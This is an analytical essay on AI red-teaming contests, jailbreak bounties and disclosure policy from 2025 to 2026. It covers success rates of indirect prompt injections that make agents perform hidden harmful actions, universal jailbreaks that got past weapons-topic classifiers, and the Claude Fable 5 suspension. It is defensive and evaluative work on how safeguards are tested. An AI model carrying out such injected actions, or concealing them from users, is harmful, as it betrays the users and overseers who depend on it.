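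*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the academic paper on the contest, reports a 100% rate of policy violations, because contestants made every model fail at least once in every kind of scenario. Both this figure and the 1.47% are correct, since the 1.47% is a success rate per attempt and the 100% reflects what a large crowd achieved in a month. A developer would naturally quote the lower figure, and a company that sells defences would quote the higher one.

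The paper also reports average success rates of 27.1% for indirect attacks, 5.7% for direct ones, and 12.7% overall. The overall rate is nearly twice that of the worst model in Gray Swan's ranking, so Zou and colleagues must have averaged or counted attempts differently. The contrast between direct and indirect attacks may still hold, but these percentages are not comparable with those in the ranking.

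Many of the 62,000 successful attacks must have exploited the same weaknesses. The contest's 22 models and 44 scenarios make only 968 combinations, and hundreds of people broke the same ones, though some combinations may have had several distinct weaknesses. The British institute, AISI, later described the contest as having "identified 62,000 vulnerabilities", which can mislead readers about how many distinct weaknesses it found.

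### Attacks that work on other companies' models

Contests on a shared platform also show whether an attack on one model works on another. Zou and colleagues chose 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including a few that were not in the contest. With one try per scenario, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten tries they worked in nearly all scenarios on most models. These rates are much higher than those in the contest because every replayed attack had already succeeded against at least one model.

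Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) said that 15% to 50% of attacks carry over to other models. A business that uses a second company's model as a backup therefore gets less protection than it might expect, since one attack may defeat both.

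Neither a model's size nor its general ability predicted its robustness well. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but its attack success rate in the ranking was slightly higher, at 2.58%.

### The indirect prompt injection contest

The next large contest focused on instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* in March 2026. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. The success rates for individual models exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

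To count, an attack had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action, such as marking an urgent message as read, and give the user no hint of it in its final reply. Software checked the action by comparing the agent's commands with the forbidden command. A language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on each of one to three criteria, and every score had to exceed 7. Dziemian and colleagues based that threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one's data. In nine of the scenarios, they used only one of the two checks.

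Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. Contestants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus in 13.

The requirement to hide the attack widened the gap between Gemini and Opus. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and 53% of those also passed the check on the reply. Only 24% of Opus's harmful actions passed that check, which implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. If every harmful action counted, Gemini's rate would be eight times Opus's instead of 17 times. Hiding matters because a user who notices an attack may be able to undo the damage, though it is too late for that if the agent has already sent someone's password to a stranger.

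Attacks again transferred from more robust models to less robust ones, but rarely the other way. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 Opus attacks on the other models, success rates ranged from 44% to 81% depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Attacks that break the most robust model therefore often work on its competitors too, which is a reason to keep them private even after that model's developer has dealt with them.

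### From a rate per attempt to the chance of a break

A rate of 0.5% sounds close to safe, but attackers rarely stop after one attempt. If every attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

Someone who makes 500 attempts against the best model in the contest has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. Against the worst model, which has a success rate of 8.5% per attempt, the same person would need only about 28 attempts for the same chance. By this estimate, the best model takes roughly 17 times as many attempts to break. That difference is useful, especially if developers can spot and block someone during the extra attempts, but it doesn't make the model safe from a patient attacker.

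The attempts were not really independent, so the formula can mislead. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of 324 each. If every attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success and contestants had spread their efforts evenly, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, although contestants may also have neglected a few.

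If those 24 scenarios were unbreakable, a person who made 500 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario would succeed about 35% of the time, because 13 of the 37 can be broken and 500 attempts are almost always enough to break those. A person who could choose a weak scenario would succeed more than 99% of the time. The 92% figure lies between these two, and which figure best fits an attacker depends on whether they need one particular result or will accept any.

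The rate also reflects how hard it is to find a working attack more than how often that attack works once found. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had originally beaten, the ones on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. Someone who has found or bought such an attack can therefore expect to succeed within two tries on average. A company that deploys an agent is also at risk, because the agent may read thousands of outside documents a day and a single planted document can be enough for an attack to succeed.

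Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because contestants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. That reasoning is fair for human attackers with little information, but the contest did not establish how often a stronger attacker could succeed. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reported that OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it faced in a replica of this contest, where people had succeeded in only a small share. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) found that published defences with strong reported results failed against attackers who adapted to them, including people in a paid contest.

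### What distorts a ranking

The rankings in these contests are less precise than they look. In the agent challenge, OpenAI's o3 joined near the end and faced about 14,000 conversations, while most models faced between 60,000 and 120,000. Its rate of 2.50% put it sixth, but the margin of error from chance is about 0.25 percentage points either way, which covers every place from fourth to eighth. Zou and colleagues warn that joining late may have inflated o3's rate, because contestants could start with attacks they had perfected on other models. GPT-5.1 entered the 2026 contest at the start of the second main round, so its rate comes only from that round's scenarios and from contestants who had already practiced.

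Payment rules can also change the rates. In the agent challenge, contestants gained nothing on the leaderboard by breaking the same scenario on the same model twice, so once they had broken the easy scenarios they had a reason to move on to the hard ones. Suppose 10% of attempts on a model succeed in one scenario and 1% in another. A contestant who keeps trying until she breaks each once will need about 10 attempts for the first and 100 for the second, a success rate of two in 110, or 1.8%. If she had divided her attempts evenly, it would have been 5.5%. A rival model that breaks in 5.5% of attempts in both scenarios has a rate of 5.5% however she divides her attempts. The rival therefore looks three times worse under this payment rule, even though the two models are equally weak on average.

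Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They identified five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios with minimal changes, and in four of the five a single person had contributed every example. Some models' rates might have looked noticeably better if one of those people had not taken part.

Effort varied less between models. Each contestant saw the models under different random names, listed alphabetically, so no model was always at the top. Most models were attacked by between 130 and 160 people, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues reasonably conclude that large differences, such as that between 0.5% and 8.5%, reflect the models themselves. The results give little support for distinguishing between models that are next to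 each other in the table.

The models also did not all face the same test. Three of them could not process images and skipped the computer-use scenarios, in which Gemini did worst, with a rate of 16.2%. Gemini would still have come last without those scenarios, but by a smaller margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also older than Opus 4.5. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

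On that replay, Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer last. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL and 51% of the time against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. But the collection included up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, so models that had failed often in the contest were retested on many attacks that had already worked against them. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks in the collection came from successes against Opus.

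Most of the models also ran in a weaker form than their customers might use. Dziemian and colleagues turned off the reasoning mode on most of them, to make the comparison fair to models without one, and asked developers to switch off any classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. The ranking therefore compares the training of the underlying models. A company with a mediocre model and excellent classifiers would rank low, even if its product were hard to attack.

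Meta entered one model, SecAlign 70B, that its researchers had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless place it among the open models, which they found generally less robust than Claude and GPT. The special training evidently did not make it as robust as the leading developers' models.

Neither ranking accounts for over-refusal. In the agent challenge, Gray Swan paid $10,000 for examples of it but ranked models only by successful attacks.

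### Public findings on an open model

OpenAI, by contrast, held a red-teaming challenge in August 2025 whose findings were public. The challenge covered gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released that month that anyone can download and run. It ran on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, and offered $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported flaws. Entrants competed on the quality of their findings, much as in Twitter's bias bounty.

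Anyone can download gpt-oss-20b and check the results, whereas a reader who doubts a finding about Claude has to rely on Anthropic, which may have changed the system since. Publishing the results also has a permanent drawback, because OpenAI cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI could accept this more easily for a small open model than for its most capable one. Because the challenge had a single target and rewarded novelty, it produced a list of faults but did not measure how gpt-oss-20b compares with other models.

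### The Arena relaunched

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Anthropic and three co-sponsors funded the $300,000 prize pool, which was more than seven times that of the previous contest on the same subject. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

The sum is presumably larger partly because successes have become scarcer. Fredrikson told Kahn that developers had made their models substantially more robust since 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) claimed that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests of robustness, meaning that they scored too well to be told apart. If the success rate of attacks on a model falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, contestants need ten times as many attempts to find the same number of weaknesses, and somebody has to pay for the extra work or persuade people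 to do it unpaid.

The agents have also become risky to test. Gray Swan and outside testers check whether an agent could escape the simulated environments. Contestants must supervise the agents they attack, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists the contest's launch but no results, so the rates from March 2026 remain the Arena's most recent full comparison under human attack. Developers have since replaced the models tested, and Gray Swan's own later tests include Claude Opus 5.5.

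### How independent the platform is

Gray Swan depends on the companies it ranks. Forbes lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among its customers, and counts 11 system cards (developers' descriptions of a model's risks) that mention its work. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and co-wrote both contest papers. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises the Arena to developers as a way to find weaknesses that their own staff can't.

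Anthropic proposed the 2026 contest and advised on its design, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Anthropic's three models had attack success rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3%, and Dziemian and colleagues call the Claude family the most robust overall. A sceptic could suspect that Anthropic proposed a contest it expected to win.

There is better evidence against favouritism than for it. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, and software checked most of the harmful actions. Some sponsors' models also did badly. Meta helped develop the scenarios, and its hardened model ranked in the weaker group. Amazon also collaborated on the scenarios, and its Nova 1 Premier was among the models most easily broken in the replay. Google DeepMind's model came last by a wide margin in March, and the company helped pay for the next contest in October.

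Sponsors do get a less obvious advantage in later contests. After the agent challenge, Gray Swan gave the companies that had co-sponsored it the full set of attacks so that they could test their next models. A developer that can study 62,000 successful attacks should do better in the next contest than one that can't. Customers benefit if the developer's new model has learned to resist attacks in general, but if it has learned only to recognise the habits of the Arena's regular contestants, its rank overstates how well it would resist other attackers.

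Developers have also had some control over what the public learns. The ranking from May 2025 left seven of its 22 models unnamed at their developers' request. Zou and colleagues list Google and Amazon among the participants, but the ranking names no model from either company, so all their entries must be among the seven. Readers could see that these seven had rates between 2.99% and 4.64%, but couldn't tell which model had which rate. The paper later revealed more, including that one reusable attack had worked in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Gemini models. Dziemian and colleagues named all 13 of their models from the start.

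Besides wanting to please its customers, Gray Swan sells software that attacks models automatically and software that blocks attacks, and the claim that every agent fails helps sell both. It therefore has incentives to flatter the leading developers and to alarm everyone else. A ranking in which Claude does best but still fails would serve both purposes. That doesn't make the ranking false, but outsiders have good reason to want to check it.

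Outside researchers can check the results only in part. Dziemian and colleagues published the software for running the scenarios, along with 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. Other researchers can use the software to try new attacks on any model. Each developer in the partnership received the attacks on its own models and on open ones. Only the British and American government institutes received the full data, so only they can recalculate the rates or look for grading errors.

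In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models that includes a test of indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan said that it pays for these evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. Developers still pay for the prizes in its Arena contests, however. Gray Swan also developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with NVIDIA, which supplied one of the models at DEF CON in 2023.

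## Invite-only jailbreak bounties and the exclusions that remain, 2025 to 2026

Gray Swan published success rates for many of the models in its contests, but tests of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon have become more private. Between May 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI turned occasional invite-only bounties into permanent ones.

### Anthropic's bounty as evidence for a release

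In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened a bounty on an unreleased update to its Constitutional Classifiers. Invited researchers attacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the classifiers in place and could earn up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. The bounty closed on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a continuing programme on its new model, Claude Opus 4.

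The bounty also helped Anthropic justify releasing its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter protections, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Deployment Standard, for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain such weapons. To meet the standard, Anthropic must show through red teaming that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get that help consistently.

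Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the redacted public version of its case that it meets the AI Safety Level 3 deployment standard. Anthropic interprets the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon, and rejects the stricter reading that safeguards must stop every attempt. Under Anthropic's interpretation, finding a few jailbreaks therefore doesn't breach the standard.

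Much of the human evidence came from earlier systems, including the public demo of February 2025. Anthropic now reported how long the demo's successful entrants had worked. The four who cleared all eight levels each took at least an estimated 33 hours, with an average of 50. The demo's 3,700 total hours equal about two years of full-time work, but a skilled person could finish in little more than a working week.

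Anthropic warned that the classifiers it was about to deploy might be weaker than the demo's because they were smaller and tuned to refuse less. When it replayed successful attacks from its first bounty, the new system blocked 98.3% and the old prototype 93.1%, but the attackers had not designed them for the new system. Live testing, including the bounty, had found what Anthropic called a "small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks, and it said it could fix them all. It did not report the exact number or how many hours testers had spent looking.

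Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which allows for 36 to 73 days a year. It relied on finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly, and counted the bounty among its safeguards. When a participant reports a jailbreak and Anthropic fixes it, the bounty has worked as a safeguard, even though the jailbreak also shows that the system could be broken.

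The bounty can serve this purpose only if it attracts people who could find a jailbreak. Anthropic listed payouts of $1,500 to $26,000 and calculated that a skilled red teamer who needs 50 hours for a top-quality jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. That rate assumes success, and if only one in ten such red teamers succeeded, the average would be $52 an hour. Anthropic promised to count active participants and to watch for black markets in jailbreaks, since a bounty loses its value if finders can sell for more elsewhere.

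By March 2026, the continuing programme paid up to $35,000 and concentrated on biological threats. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to its latest model with the live classifiers, and they can report jailbreaks at any time. It pays on a sliding scale, at its sole discretion. Participants must keep the questions and all jailbreaks, even fixed ones, secret and may not name one another or describe the classifiers, but Anthropic may publish whatever they submit.

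A permanent bounty on a live system can test things the February demo could not. Anthropic, for example, uses it to check whether its monitoring detects successful attacks. But the hours of testing are harder to interpret because the system keeps changing. If participants spend 1,000 hours on each of three successive versions and find nothing, the upper bound for each version is still 3 successes per 1,000 hours, because no single version was tested for all 3,000 hours.

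### One finding in 198,000 attempts

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, gives the fullest results from Anthropic's bounties since the demo. It compares four systems, including the last-generation system, which judged the user's message and Claude's answer separately. An exchange classifier reads the two together, which makes it harder to evade but more expensive. A two-stage system saves money by having a small classifier read everything and pass about 10% of traffic to a larger one.

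The final production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As Claude writes, it computes large sets of numbers that represent the conversation so far. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability of harm. This adds almost no computation because Claude has already done most of it. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

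In the table, a high-risk finding is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of the eight test questions. The last column gives the share of real traffic that each system refused.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings that answered all eight questions | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
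| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Participants attacked the production system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, for an estimated 1,736 hours. The single high-risk finding took 30 hours.

The low refusal rate addresses the main objection to Anthropic's first null result, which came from a prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic's public summary describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was not statistically significant. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the last-generation system in the table, and the production system refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

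The improvement in robustness is less certain. The rate of high-risk findings fell from 1.9 per 100,000 attempts for the last-generation system to 0.5 for the production system. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, and there would still be a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence about attacks on all eight questions is weaker still. Participants found four of these in 695,000 attempts on the last-generation system. If the production system had been just as easy to break, the chance of finding none would have been:

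e^(−4 × 198/695) ≈ 0.32

The two-stage system's clean record is stronger evidence than the production system's, because participants made many more attempts. If the two-stage system had been as easy to break as the last-generation system, they would have had only a 4% chance of finding no complete jailbreak, so it was probably harder for them to break. But a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* discloses that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's null result therefore applied only to the people who took part. The paper gives no results from a similar expert attack on the production system. It thanks the British and American government institutes and the nonprofit FAR.AI for testing "various versions", but doesn't specify which.

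Anthropic also changed the bounty for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, reduced the payments for less complete attacks and replaced four of the eight questions. Participants received the old questions with their rubrics, which presumably helped them prepare. Anthropic also increased the payment by 5% for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail, so people who had passed the threshold had some reason to continue. The smaller payments for partial success may have discouraged people from seeking or reporting it, which would lower the count of high-risk findings without making the system any stronger.

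Anthropic's description of the result depends on what it counts as a universal jailbreak. The paper claims that no attack on the production system answered all eight questions in half as much detail as an unguarded model. However, another footnote defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on most of the target questions. The high-risk finding worked on at least six of the eight, so it appears to meet that definition. In its summary, Anthropic leaves out the "all eight" condition and says that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak".

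In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had defeated an Anthropic classifier system for about $330 and GPT-5's input classifier for about $210. But the attack took months to develop, and the researchers used accounts exempt from bans.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI ran similar programs but has disclosed less about them. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), announced in July, asked researchers to find one universal prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) repeated the format, with testing from 16 September. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal prompt and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten questions answered using several prompts.

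For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI reduced the number of questions from ten to five. It no longer listed a fixed second prize, though it could still pay for partial success at its discretion. Having fewer questions makes the challenge easier. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting the model to answer any one question, independently of the others, it has an 11% chance of succeeding on all ten and a 33% chance of succeeding on all five. A win against GPT-5.5 therefore would not show that it was weaker than GPT-5, even if OpenAI published the outcomes.

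The bounty's main prize excluded attacks that needed several prompts, although a real attacker could use them. The bounty also covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent. A null result there would be weak evidence about the same model in ChatGPT if the software around it was different. Errors in that kind of software had affected both of Anthropic's early tests.

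In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 remained in scope until 27 July, also at the higher reward. Accepted applicants still sign a non-disclosure agreement.

OpenAI's pages for these bounties don't include whether anyone won, how many people took part or how long they tried. OpenAI may have doubled the reward because nobody had claimed the smaller one, because somebody had and it wanted more reports, or because it had too few skilled applicants. By Schechter's reasoning, an unclaimed $25,000 prize would suggest a minimum price for a jailbreak, but outsiders don't know whether the prize went unclaimed. OpenAI could publish the number of attempts, hours and successes without revealing a technique, as Anthropic did in January.

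### What the public programmes still exclude

People who have not been accepted into a private bounty can use OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, but it does not cover jailbreaks. At its launch in March 2026, the program offered to pay for reports of attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to evade account bans (OpenAI, 2026). Quinn reports a maximum reward of $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security flaws at the time.

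OpenAI's reason for excluding jailbreaks has changed little since 2023. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes the company as wanting to "reward for bug fixes", and every report must describe a problem that OpenAI can address through clear steps. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. But it pays for jailbreaks only in its biology bounty, and the difficulty of fixing them doesn't explain this exception.

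*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI's 50% success threshold for agent hijacks as far too demanding. A malicious web page that hijacks 5% of the agents that read it would fail this test, yet the attacker could expect 500 successes if 10,000 agents read the page. The rules quoted in the post do allow unreliable attacks with a high impact, but the researcher has to prove that the result was not a fluke.

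According to the post, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post gives the programme's start as July 2025, eight months before its public launch, so its figures may include an earlier, private phase. Its author thinks the most likely explanation for the low figures is that OpenAI's products were already fairly robust, but also suggests that too few people may have known about the bounty or that OpenAI may have been rejecting reports to save money. OpenAI does not publish its rejections, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

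OpenAI's changes of November 2026 appear to leave the exclusion in place. The new payments Pogorelec describes are for security vulnerabilities, and neither that article nor Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* mentions any change for jailbreaks. In an example from OpenAI that Clubic cites, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577 with bonuses, slightly more than OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons.

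Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks entirely from any vulnerability-reporting programmes they have, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release.

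Google's explanation is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers to collect reports through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Anthropic tested something close to this in 2025. It divided about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty into an earlier and a later half. A language model wrote variations on the earlier prompts, and Anthropic trained a classifier on these. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic needed less than an hour to train a new classifier and up to two hours to evaluate it, although deploying it could take days.

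This only partly supports the reply to Google. Many of the later prompts presumably came from the same people and resembled their earlier ones, so the classifier had an easier task than it would against a new attacker. It also refused more harmless questions, with wrongful refusals on biology questions from the graduate-level test GPQA rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expects some new attacks to need entirely different defences. Google's reason is therefore fairly strong for misbehaviour of every kind, but much weaker for a short list of weapons topics that a classifier can cover.

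Google's product forms are also poorly suited to reporting serious jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but could not describe the technique that produced it. Neither form guaranteed that anyone would act on the report. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

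Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may encourage this silence. If a company acknowledges a report and somebody later uses the jailbreak to cause harm, the report could help show the company was negligent. They cite legal scholars who have warned of this incentive in general, but they have no direct evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence, which could also result from an understaffed safety team.

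### The dispute over confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave oppose publishing a working jailbreak for weapons knowledge before the developer can fix it. They accept that non-disclosure agreements reduce a real danger, but object to how much the agreements cover and how long they last. Security researchers have traditionally given a company a few months to fix a flaw before they publish it, and could warn other affected companies in the meantime. No such time limit appears in Anthropic's or OpenAI's published rules.

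Some details of a jailbreak may need to stay secret for longer than a few months, because publishing the full prompt after a fixed delay could still help someone make a weapon. A repair may block the reported version but not a close variation, and an attack on one company's model may also work on another's, as happened in Gray Swan's contests.

But when an attack works across models, there is also a reason to tell other developers. Someone who jailbreaks Claude through Anthropic's bounty and suspects that the same technique works on Gemini may need Anthropic's permission to warn Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the legal position ambiguous. Anthropic could pass on the warning itself, since it belongs to the same industry body as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which has an agreement to share such information. But participants can't ensure that Anthropic does so, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave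 want the members to disclose how much they use the agreement.

Participants also have little recourse if they think a company has graded their work unfairly. A developer benefits from being able to announce that nobody found a universal jailbreak, so it has an incentive to set a high threshold or treat a finding as minor. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to fix them. Neither he nor Barton-Cooper identifies a valid jailbreak that either bounty wrongly rejected. However, a participant would need permission to publish such a case, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that the grading is fair.

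At least for the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, participants in Anthropic's bounty received retired questions with their rubrics, so it is too strong to describe the rubrics in both bounties as unseen. These examples let participants estimate how Anthropic will grade an answer before they submit it. They don't give participants an independent appeal, and outsiders still can't judge whether the rubrics are reasonable.

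The agreements probably also affect who takes part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought that signing an agreement was "a lot to ask". They also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". A few comments don't show how many capable people stay away, but a null result is weaker evidence of robustness if the best jailbreakers do.

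Some people who refuse to sign a strict non-disclosure agreement will publish on social media instead, where criminals can read the technique as soon as the developer does. The agreement can therefore cause some of the leaks it is meant to prevent. In May 2025, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public platforms. This helps it respond once a technique is public, but hearing from the finder first would be safer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let participants describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed, while keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret. Anthropic has since opened a channel for jailbreaks related to cyberattacks that requires no non-disclosure agreement, but it still requires one for biology.

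## The dispute over Claude Fable 5, June 2026 onward

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, within days of its release. Their work was not part of any contest, so no published rules defined success. The US government thought the finding serious enough to bar foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone for almost three weeks.

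### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic sold one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was available only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for companies that defend important software. Fable 5 was released for general sale on 9 June with the safeguards in place. When its classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead.

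Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an idea of the capabilities the safeguards were blocking. It includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points out of 16, against 5.56 for Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of this test, after an average of 27 turns. But the task was openly to build an attack, so the figure doesn't show how well the safeguards would work against someone who hid that purpose.

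Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) relied mainly on human testers for its evidence about jailbreaks. An external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Other outside organisations had found no universal jailbreak for long agentic tasks, although Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

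AISI progressed faster than that wording suggests. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. The bounty's participants had found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. An hour of AISI's time was evidently far more productive than an average hour in the bounty, so the combined total of hours is not very informative.

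Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued three days after the launch, that the American government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" without finding a universal jailbreak. The statement no longer mentioned AISI's progress, and neither did Quartz (2026) when it repeated the claim.

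The public can spend far more than thousands of hours trying to jailbreak a model. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a million of 300 million users, or 300 people, had each spent an hour a day trying to jailbreak it, they would have passed the bounty's 1,000 hours on the fourth day. In Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, Sally Vincent, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, also warned that claims of jailbreak resistance reflect a single moment.

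### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department issued the order under its export powers, and CNAS called this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI developers to consider whether they needed a way to identify their users.

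According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so most of what the public knows about its reasons comes from one official's post and unnamed sources. The Hacker News, a security news site, collected these accounts. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, wrote on X that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak while testing Fable. He said Anthropic had refused to fix it and had put sales of a consumer product ahead of safety. Several news organisations identified the partner as Amazon and reported that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. According to the Wall Street Journal, Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get information that could aid cyberattacks and that Fable 5 should have withheld.

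Semafor reported a different motive two days later. Its sources said officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access. It was unclear who the group was, how it had got in, or how the government had found out. If that fear drove the decision, arguing about the severity of Amazon's jailbreak could not have resolved the dispute.

The conditions for lifting the order were just as vague. Willison quoted a press report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution, short of perfect jailbreak resistance, might be an "attitude fix" by Anthropic.

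On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

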